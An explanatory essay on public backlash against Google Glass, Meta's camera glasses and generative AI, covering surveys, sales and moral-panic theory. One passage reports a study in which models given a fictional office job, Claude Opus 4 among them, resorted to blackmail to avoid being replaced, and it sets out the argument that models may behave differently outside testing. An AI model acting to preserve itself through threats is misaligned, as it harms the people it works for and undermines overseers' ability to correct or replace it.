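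O'Sullivan mainly blames public hostility. He cites Astro Teller, the head of the Google laboratory that developed Glass, who said in 2015 that bad publicity had made it fail. YouGov's own poll of May 2013 supports this view, since 54 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable interacting with a wearer. But the bad publicity was also about bugs and poor battery life, and Teller blamed Google for failing to make clear that Glass was a prototype. When Pollfish asked why people would not buy Glass, 18.6 per cent mentioned privacy, while 28 per cent mentioned its looks, 27 per cent its price and 20.6 per cent its uselessness. A small survey of 130 people by students at Imperial College London also found that privacy mattered less than price to buyers of wearable devices.

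Objections to how Glass looked are hard to separate from concerns about privacy. In the BiTE poll, 45 per cent thought Glass would be too socially awkward or too irritating to wear. Some of them probably disliked having a computer on their face, while others expected people to think they were filming. Both groups would give the same answer to a survey question about embarrassment.

Price explains Glass's low sales in 2013 better than the low interest in it. The Explorer edition was too expensive for most people, but only a tenth of BiTE's respondents were willing to wear Glass regularly, even though they could ignore the price. Google would also presumably have charged less for a mass-market version.

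Only 5.4 per cent of Pollfish's respondents objected to the battery. Most had never worn Glass, so they could hardly have known how bad it was. Mark Frydenberg, who used two units with his students, told Bentley University that the battery lasted less than an hour and that the device often overheated and shut down. A fault like this would do little to deter the first buyers, but it would matter a lot once reviewers and early users told others about it.

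The remaining explanation is that Glass had no clear use. In the BiTE poll, 44 per cent found none of its known features desirable. Frydenberg said that Google had offered solutions without identifying a problem, and Babak Parviz, one of the engineers who started the project, had asked why anyone would put such a thing on their head. In 2015 ABI Research's *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015* judged the case for general-purpose consumer glasses weak, and noted that people with good eyesight had no other reason to wear glasses.

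The workplace edition is a partial test of this explanation. A surgeon could use Glass to record an operation or consult a colleague with both hands busy, and a warehouse worker could read a list without putting down a box. Glass lasted about six years in workplaces, compared with less than two among consumers, which suggests that a definite task helped, but it remained a niche product even there. Employers also remove some other obstacles, because they pay for the device, decide what staff wear and can tell everyone in the building about the camera.

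### Glasses that people bought

Facebook (now Meta) and EssilorLuxottica released Ray-Ban Stories in September 2021. The glasses cost $299 and looked like ordinary sunglasses, apart from two small camera lenses. They were not a hit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs by that February, and that fewer than one in ten were still used each month.

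The companies released the Ray-Ban Meta in October 2023, also from $299. It had a better camera and speakers, and soon gained an AI assistant that could answer questions about what the wearer saw. According to iDrop News' *The Price of Privacy*, EssilorLuxottica sold about 2 million pairs of Meta glasses in 2023 and 2024 combined, then more than 7 million in 2025.

| | Google Glass, 2013 | Meta's glasses, by 2026 |
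|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,500 | About $300 to $800 |
| Appearance | Obvious computer on one side of the face | Ordinary-looking frames, many of them Ray-Bans |
| Screen | Above the right eye | None on most models |
| Battery life | Less than an hour in heavy use | 8 hours, according to Meta |
| Video | 720p | 3K, with far more detail |
| Main uses | Messages, directions, photographs | Photographs, music, calls, AI assistant |
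| Sign that the wearer is filming | Glow from the screen | Small light on the frame |

The prices come from Bode (2026). The battery and video figures for Meta's glasses come from Hammond (2026), *The Internet Is Furious Over Meta's AI Glasses but Sales Are Booming*.

People had also become used to strangers holding up cameras in public and talking aloud into earphones. Just over half of American adults owned a smartphone in 2013, compared with about nine in ten by 2024.

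The Ray-Bans also had a camera, and it was harder to spot than the one on Glass. If fear of hidden cameras had been the main obstacle to Glass, the Ray-Bans should have had at least as much trouble. The simplest explanation for their success is that buyers cared more about price, looks and usefulness than about privacy.

Hostility may still have hurt Glass in a way that the newer glasses escaped for a while. Glass was easy to spot, so its wearers faced jokes and suspicion. Few people noticed the camera in a pair of Ray-Bans, so wearers were spared the embarrassment, although they could still film the people around them. The Ray-Ban name also helped. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, argues that nearly everybody is comfortable with Ray-Ban, while fewer people are comfortable with Meta.

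Too much changed between 2013 and 2023 to tell from this comparison how much each cause contributed. Ray-Ban Stories narrow the possibilities a little, because they already had the low price, familiar frames and well-known brand but sold only modestly. Something else must have helped their successor, most likely that it did more things well.

### The backlash of 2026

The protection did not last. In early 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, a Meta subcontractor, were labelling customers' videos to train Meta's AI. The workers described footage of people in the bathroom and having sex. Wearers had agreed to this labelling in the terms of use for the AI features, though some may not have known they were recording. British regulators opened an investigation in March, according to Social Media Today.

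Reports of covert filming followed. Videos emerged of men using the glasses to record and harass women, and people began to call the devices "pervert glasses". Some owners paid hackers to disable the light that comes on during recording, which led Meta to update the glasses. *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a new market in apps that warn people when camera glasses are nearby.

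New York's state courts banned all camera glasses from July, and Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins, privacy fears challenge tech's next big bet* (2026) reports that Wetherspoon, one of Britain's largest pub chains, restricted them. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports that Norway's government said in October it would propose a temporary ban in selected places such as beaches, schools and museums. It also reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended clearer recording signals and limits on continuous recording, and it describes an Australian proposal to restrict the glasses in federal offices.

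The stigma also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that it was influencing whether owners wore their glasses at all. In The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026), a correspondent recalls a parent at an open-air play accusing him of secretly filming the young cast. He was wearing the glasses as plain sunglasses, having lost the charging case a year earlier. Once people know that ordinary frames can hide a camera, a wearer has no easy way to show that he isn't recording.

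Meta unveiled a version without a camera, the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, in September. A few days earlier, *Meta's next smart glasses might not have a camera at all* (Hall, 2026) had linked the plan to privacy concerns. Meta may also have had other reasons, since *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review* (Bell, 2026) found that the battery lasted much longer. The new model still has microphones, so it removes the fear of secret filming but not of secret sound recording.

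Competitors may have reacted too. *Apple delays smart glasses over privacy fears, launch expected in 2027* (Hall, 2026) covers a report that privacy concerns had delayed Apple's first pair. Apple has not confirmed this, and earlier reports had already given 2027 as the launch year.

### Did the backlash slow sales?

Sales were still growing fast in the first half of 2026, but growth then appears to have slowed. EssilorLuxottica's *Résultats T2/S1 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled year on year in the second quarter. Its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that revenue from wearables grew by 20 per cent year on year in the third quarter, from 402 million to 486 million euros. Wearables also include Nuance Audio, a line of glasses with built-in hearing aids, but this difference could explain the slowdown only if sales of the hearing glasses had collapsed.

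Market researchers disagree about how fast the glasses were selling before that:

| Firm | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | First half | AI glasses | 263% |
| Omdia | First half | AI glasses, 4.2 million units | 127% |
| IDC | Second quarter | All smart eyewear, 3.5 million units | 35% |

Counterpoint's estimate appears in Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Omdia's in EconoTimes, and IDC's in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). The firms define the market differently, and all three count deliveries to shops, which can exceed sales to customers.

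Growth seems to have slowed before the summer. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, notes that Counterpoint's figure for glasses without a screen was up 258 per cent from a year earlier but only 22 per cent from the previous six months. Omdia estimates that Meta shipped 3.4 million pairs in the first half of 2026, slightly below the average half-year in 2025 if EssilorLuxottica's total of 7 million is right. Christmas sales make the second half of any year stronger, so this does not prove that demand had fallen.

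The timing fits the idea that the backlash hurt sales. Revenue was still almost doubling from April to June, but growth dropped sharply from July to September, when talk of "pervert glasses" peaked. EssilorLuxottica's shares had also nearly halved in a year, and analysts named privacy among the causes, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

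But several other things happened in the same months. Sales had already more than tripled in 2025, and it is harder to keep doubling sales from a larger base. Meta had also launched new models in September 2025, which probably raised the earlier sales that the 2026 quarter was compared with. Some customers may have been waiting for Meta's next models, which it announced a week before the quarter ended, or for the glasses that Google planned to release by the end of 2026. Meta had also annoyed existing owners by planning to charge for heavy use of a feature that makes nearby voices louder. It paused the plan in August after complaints.

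China offers a rough check, because Meta does not sell its glasses there. 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that sales of AI and augmented-reality devices grew by 108 per cent in the first quarter but by only 10 per cent in the third. The research firm behind the figures attributed the slowdown to AI glasses without a screen, while sales of all-in-one glasses with a screen more than doubled. A scandal about Meta's glasses can hardly explain much of the slowdown in China. Buyers may have been tiring of screenless glasses from any brand, although China has different brands and prices, and its market may have slowed for local reasons.

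Meta's accounts do not show how well its camera glasses sell, because they combine revenue from the glasses and virtual-reality headsets under one division, Reality Labs. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, puts the division's third-quarter revenue at 443 million dollars, which is about 6 per cent less than a year before.

The backlash probably contributed to the slowdown, but these figures can't show by how much. Sales of the camera-free model would be better evidence. If it takes a large share of sales from otherwise similar glasses in the same shops, buyers are probably avoiding the camera, though longer battery life or a difference in price could also explain the shift. Figures on use would help too, because sales figures include glasses that their owners have stopped wearing.

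### Which fears of 2013 came true?

In Toluna's Australian survey of 500 people about Glass, 40 per cent worried that others would record them without their knowledge. Some owners of camera glasses now do this, and some have deliberately disabled the light that was supposed to prevent it. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but with more than 9 million pairs sold, even a tiny share of owners could produce a steady supply of covert videos.

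Another 43 per cent feared that private actions would more easily become public. This has happened to women whose harassers posted the footage online. The people whom the workers in Nairobi watched lost their privacy in a different way, and many of them were the glasses' owners or their families. Critics in 2013 mostly imagined a wearer spying on strangers, and said less about a company's staff watching footage from the wearer's own camera.

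There is less evidence for two other fears. Of the Australians, 42 per cent worried about hacking, but the main scandal so far involved people Meta's contractor had hired to watch the videos. Drivers wearing Glass concerned 56 per cent. Meta's most popular models have no screen, so their record would be of little use in judging the danger of reading messages while driving.

Much of this harm was possible without smart glasses. Phones and cheap spy cameras can film people secretly, and the Kodak could secretly photograph them in the 1890s. Smart glasses make this easier because the wearer can film at eye level during a conversation, with both hands free and no phone in sight. Glass could do this too, but it was so conspicuous that its critics' warnings fit the later glasses better than Glass itself.

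Face recognition on camera glasses has come closer but is not yet common. In 2013 Google refused to allow face-recognition apps on Glass. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Metas to a face-search website and other online databases, and showed that they could find strangers' names and home addresses within minutes. iDrop News describes Meta's plan for a face-recognition feature known internally as "Name Tag". An internal document obtained by the *New York Times* proposed launching it when civil society groups would be busy with "other concerns". Seventy-five such groups signed a letter warning that stalkers, abusers and federal agents could use the feature to identify people silently. In July 2026 Meta was still considering the feature.

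## Is there a panic about generative AI, and has it slowed adoption?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within five months, New York City had blocked it on school networks, Italy's privacy regulator had forced OpenAI to withdraw it there, and thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Several commentators predicted a new technology panic. Four years after the launch, most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about half use chatbots.

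### Dutch news and opinion in 2023

Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands in the first ten months of 2023. They also tested whether news coverage moved public opinion in the same direction, using articles from eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites. Software translated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and labelled it negative, neutral or positive. An article's score was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones.

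Over the same ten months, the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times. The usable sample shrank from 1,212 people in the first round to 750 in the last. Panel members had also said which papers and sites they read, so the researchers could estimate how much of the coverage each person had seen.

| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
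| Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Will make society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The number of articles rose at first and then fell. Over the ten months, the share of negative sentences decreased and the share of neutral ones increased.

Dutch public opinion of AI dipped in March and April, around the time of the open letter and the Italian suspension, then recovered. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more favourable views, but their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the trend starts from the low point in spring. Over the whole period, the average hardly changed and stayed a little below 4, the middle of the scale, which indicates mild pessimism throughout.

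Reading the news made people more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 54 per cent of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure. But exposure made no detectable difference to whether people thought ChatGPT would be good or bad for society. This is only weak evidence against the idea that newspapers create panics, because these newspapers were not spreading much alarm.

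Data from ten months in one country can't show how other countries reacted, or what happened once far more people had used the technology. The panel was not a random sample, and people who join online panels may like technology more than most people do. The software also scored only sentences that named ChatGPT, so it would have missed much of a story about faked photographs or human extinction.

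The English-language press may have behaved differently. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. The two results are compatible, because Dubèl and colleagues' Dutch articles begin a month after the launch and so can't show whether coverage became more negative in December 2022.

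They also suggest that a panic may not have happened yet, since past panics mostly concerned children and few children were using ChatGPT in 2023. This explanation looks more plausible now that parents have sued chatbot companies over their teenagers' deaths.

### What Americans think of AI

In Pew Research Center polls, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and it was still 50 per cent in 2025. The rise meets the "concern" criterion for a moral panic, but the concern has lasted too long to meet the "volatility" criterion.

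Concern has not eased in the newest polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC polled in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 63 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, but only 2 per cent too slowly. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did.

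Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) told AP-NORC that the pace was too fast. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Most of the rest expected an equal mixture or were unsure.

Young adults are the most pessimistic. Of those under 30, 48 per cent expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Yet people under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. If people mainly distrusted technologies that arrived late in their lives, as Smiley and Fisher's work suggests, older adults should be more pessimistic.

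### How many people use it

The answer depends on how surveys define use. Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University report, counted people who had used a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, in the past week. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* counted those who used AI at least six days a week.

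Surveys of workers vary in the same way. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which measures any use for work among people aged 18 to 64. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) covers a study by Gallup and two partners that counted employees who use AI at least weekly.

| Source | Date | Who | What counts as use | Share | Earlier figure |
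|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Adults | Ever using chatbots | 49% | 33% in 2024 |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Adults | Using chatbots daily | 24% | |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Adults | Using a language model in the past week | 65% | 52% in early 2025 |
| Edelman | Aug 2026 | Adults | Using AI at least six days a week | 19% | 8% in March 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Employed adults | Ever using chatbots for work tasks | 38% | |
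| Nordqvist | May 2026 | Employed, aged 18–64 | Using generative AI for their job | 45.2% | 40.7% in Nov 2025 |
| Chalfant | Published Oct 2026 | Employees | Using AI at least weekly | 28% | |

These figures do not fit together well. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain why Elon's figure for people who had used a chatbot in the past week (65 per cent) is higher than Pew's for people who had ever used one (49 per cent). Some people may have counted the AI summaries in search results, which 60 per cent of adults told Pew they read. Daily use is just as uncertain, since Pew's figure for February is three times Edelman's for March.

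Even Pew's own questions produce different figures. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew figure of 21 per cent for workers who use AI in their jobs, which comes from an older question about whether AI does at least some of a person's work. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to check an email might answer yes to one question and no to the other.

Comparing each survey with its own earlier results is safer, and every series in the table that has an earlier figure rose. Pew changed its wording between 2024 and 2026, which may account for part of its increase. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 23, 34 and then 44 per cent in 2026, though the wording of this question also changed in the last year. The backlash may have slowed adoption, but it has not stopped this growth.

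Many of the new users don't use AI for much. According to Nordqvist, generative AI accounted for 6.3 per cent of all working hours in May 2026 and saved workers about 2.2 per cent of their time, or a little under an hour in a 40-hour week. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative, but that these employees were already more likely to have good jobs.

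People are selective about what they use AI for. In Pew's February survey, 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to search for information, 13 per cent to get news and 4 per cent for companionship. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share who asked chatbots about the midterm elections at 8 per cent. AP-NORC's figure was 21 per cent, but that included people who only planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

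### Are worried people staying away?

Thinking that AI is developing too fast is no reason to avoid today's chatbots, just as wanting stricter car laws is no reason to stop driving.

Stated plans to avoid AI do not predict behaviour well either. Gallup's *AI* describes an earlier poll in which 64 per cent of adults planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. Only 41 per cent never used generative AI, so at least 23 per cent of adults were already using it while planning to resist it.

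In the same poll, 71 per cent of daily users thought AI was just the latest in a long line of useful technologies, compared with 35 per cent of people who never used generative AI. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as use spreads. But people who like AI are more likely to start using it, which would produce the same gap. Young adults use AI most but are gloomy about it, which makes Gallup's explanation less convincing.

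Non-users' reasons for staying away are better evidence of whether opposition matters. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), who carried out the February survey for Pew, asked non-users about five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major one. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use a chatbot and fewer than a fifth cited fear of being judged. Worries about privacy and accuracy probably keep some people away, and critics may have helped spread them. However, none of the five reasons was a moral objection, such as harm to artists, workers or the environment, so the survey can't show how many people refuse on principle.

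About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, while 21 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of that 21 per cent started and nobody else did, use would rise from 49 to about 60 per cent of adults.

### Faster than the PC and the internet?

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the GenAI Adoption Tracker, have compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. About 20 per cent used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30 per cent used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

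The comparison with the PC and the internet favors AI because both were more expensive to start using. IBM's cheapest PC cost 1,565 dollars, which is more than 5,000 in today's money, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT could spread quickly because PCs and the internet were already widespread. It was free and ran on devices that most people already owned.

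The starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Apple sold a home computer in 1977, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2020. Counting from 2020 would add more than two years to AI's adoption period and make its rise look less steep. A person can also count as an AI user after asking a chatbot a single question, which takes much less commitment than buying a PC.

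None of this shows how fast AI would have spread if nobody had objected. Looking at places where someone tried to stop people from using it can help answer that.

### A school ban and a national suspension

In January 2023 New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices. It cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the answers. Schools could ask for an exemption, and pupils could still use it on their phones or at home. In May the head of the department, David Banks, lifted the ban and wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers.

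The ban is very unlikely to have kept pupils away from ChatGPT, and teenagers elsewhere were taking it up quickly. Pew found that the share of American teenagers who had used it for schoolwork rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 26 per cent in 2024.

The worry that chatbots would harm learning was reasonable. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested it with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where chatbots weren't allowed. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the later loss. The result supports controlling how pupils use chatbots in lessons, but blocking chatbots on school networks doesn't stop pupils using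 them for homework.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Eleven days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no means of keeping out children under 13. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

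David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists in Australia, used the suspension as a natural experiment. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Compared with output in the other countries, Italian output fell by about half on the first two working days after the suspension, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban but lost working time doing so.

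A fall of half is surprisingly large, since it would mean that a great many programmers already depended on a four-month-old tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effect varied with experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that Italians got around the block is therefore more convincing than the early estimate of how much it reduced programmers' output.

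Italy's regulator prompted changes to ChatGPT, and some of the privacy controls it demanded became available outside Italy. But the suspension lasted only four weeks and stopped few determined users.

### Where opposition has worked

Opponents have had more success against data centres, the large warehouses of computers where companies train and run their AI models. These use a lot of electricity and often water. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted in October that data centres had become prominent in major political races. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire, and Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

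These votes had much in common with the successful campaigns against supersonic flight and rental scooters. Opponents needed to win over only one town at a time. A data centre's neighbours worry about their electricity bills, water and air, while most of its users live somewhere else. Residents who use chatbots also lose nothing when their town rejects a data centre, because the company can build elsewhere. The results don't reflect national opinion, since these proposals are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong.

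If enough towns refuse data centers, computing power could become scarcer and AI services slower or more expensive. Opposition could then slow adoption even if it persuaded no users to stop, but the surveys of use show no sign of this so far.

Workers and authors have also made gains. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from making them use it. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement concerned the pirated downloads, and the company could continue to train on books it bought.

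### A forecast that the fear would fade

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, May 2023) argued that panics about new technologies follow a predictable cycle. Fear is low while few people know of a technology, then rises as campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm. It declines once the public uses the technology, and eventually people laugh at the earlier fears. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, and an ITIF press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, said the peak was close. They advised governments to make no new rules aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage.

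Their employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation. ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but its donors have included technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell generative AI and would gain from a pause in regulation. That funding doesn't make the forecast wrong, and anyone can now check it.

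The prediction about the peak was partly right, since the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stopped rising after 2023. But that share didn't fall as use grew, although the cycle predicts that it should. The share of American adults using ChatGPT more than doubled from 2023 to 2026, while majorities continued to say that AI was moving too fast. Political opposition has also grown, as the votes on data centres show.

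Grady and Castro could reply that the decline is still to come, since they gave no date for it. In their example of printed novels, the alarm lasted for most of the nineteenth century. A forecast this open-ended is almost impossible to disprove, so it is a poor basis for telling governments when to act. And if governments wait until the public has embraced a technology, it will be hard to change, as Collingridge warned.

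They were right about several exaggerations. According to one headline, AI would affect the jobs of 80 per cent of American workers, but the research behind it estimated that 80 per cent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. They also accepted that faked videos, new cyberattacks and disputes over intellectual property were real risks. But they treated a newspaper report about a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot as a repeat of the nineteenth-century claim that novels drove people to suicide. Resemblance to an old false alarm isn't evidence that a new report is false, and courts have since had to consider several similar cases.

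### Warnings from AI researchers

Grady and Castro treat tabloid stories about killer robots and warnings from computer scientists as part of the same panic. The wording may be similar, but the grounds differ. A reporter who writes that a chatbot has fallen in love with him is describing an odd conversation, while researchers who fear losing control of AI base that fear on an argument about how companies build it.

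Developers train a model by rewarding the outputs they want, but nobody can yet reliably tell from its parameters what it has learned to pursue. A model might therefore behave well in training and tests but differently elsewhere. A more capable model could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

Parts of this argument can be tested. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies a fictional office job with access to email. In one scenario the model came across messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would do this in a real office, but it does show that training had not ruled out such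 behaviour.

Expert opinion on AI is divided, but experts are much more hopeful than the public about its effect on work. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. The Next Web cites Pew's finding that 73 per cent of AI experts, but only 23 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

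Financial interests make warnings about AI harder to interpret. Grady and Castro point out that Elon Musk signed the open letter and founded a rival AI company within a month. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October 2026, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype is that such warnings can advertise a product's power. But a real slowdown would cost these companies money, so it is hard to dismiss all of the warnings as marketing.

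### Which harms have appeared so far?

Fraud is the clearest case. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were fake. Nobody knows how much fraud AI has added, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a message or imitate a voice.

Faked sexual images have also become a serious problem. The photographer arrested in 1888 for putting women's heads on other women's bodies had to do it by hand. In January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company, edit photographs of women and girls to remove their clothes, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

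The evidence on chatbots and suicide is harder to judge. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The next year, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's replies had discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had declared bankruptcy.

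Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave a child in crisis dangerous answers, which is reason enough to change the product, but not whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in that state even if it makes none of them worse, and some may have found help through it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers with and without access over time.

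Studies of young workers have produced mixed results. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but that there were no widespread job losses overall. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

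At about the time ChatGPT arrived, interest rates rose and technology firms that had over-hired during the pandemic cut back. Some of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, were also the most affected by those changes. AI probably explains part of the American gap, but the Canadian figures are a reason not to blame it for every weak job market for beginners. The mass unemployment that some people predicted in 2023 has not happened.

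It is also unclear whether fears about AI in elections are justified. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI-generated media in the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. That finding may already be out of date, because Nieman Lab reported that spending to promote AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. It is not known how many votes, if any, these advertisements changed.

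The broadest fears are about human relationships. In the Elon survey, 69 per cent of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, much as the Knights of Columbus worried about the telephone in 1926. When Pew asked adults about their own lives, only 7 per cent said chatbots hurt their relationships, and 6 per cent said chatbots helped them. But people may not notice a slow change in themselves, and 39 per cent of the language-model users in the Elon survey already thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

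## Does early opposition predict whether a technology spreads?

Popular lists of technology panics can't show whether early opposition predicts a technology's spread, because their compilers start with successful technologies, such as radio or the bicycle, and then look for early objections to them. Few people search 1970s newspapers for complaints about quadraphonic sound, a four-speaker format that had mostly disappeared by the end of that decade. At best, such a list shows what share of successful technologies met a backlash, but calculating the likelihood ratio also requires the share of failed technologies that did.

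Professional forecasters have no sales history for a product before launch, so they often borrow the growth curve of similar earlier products. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) calls this forecasting by analogy and treats choosing the analogies as a separate task. Someone who argues that a new gadget will spread because people once feared radio is informally doing the same thing, and will predict success if they compare the gadget only with technologies that succeeded.

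### Newspaper clippings as evidence

The best-known collection of old warnings about new technologies is Pessimists Archive, an online project run by Louis Anslow that reprints newspaper clippings. The clippings are useful primary sources because they give a date, a place and the exact words, which lets readers catch errors like the margarine warning about "vitamins" that somebody misdated to 1886.

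Old newspaper clippings are weak evidence of how many people were worried about a technology. Digitised archives hold millions of newspaper pages, so a patient search will turn up a hostile remark about almost anything. Papers also reprinted one another's items, so a single doctor's opinion could appear in dozens of towns. Some of the most quotable pieces were jokes. "Bicycle face" looks like a medical consensus in clippings, although most physicians doubted it.

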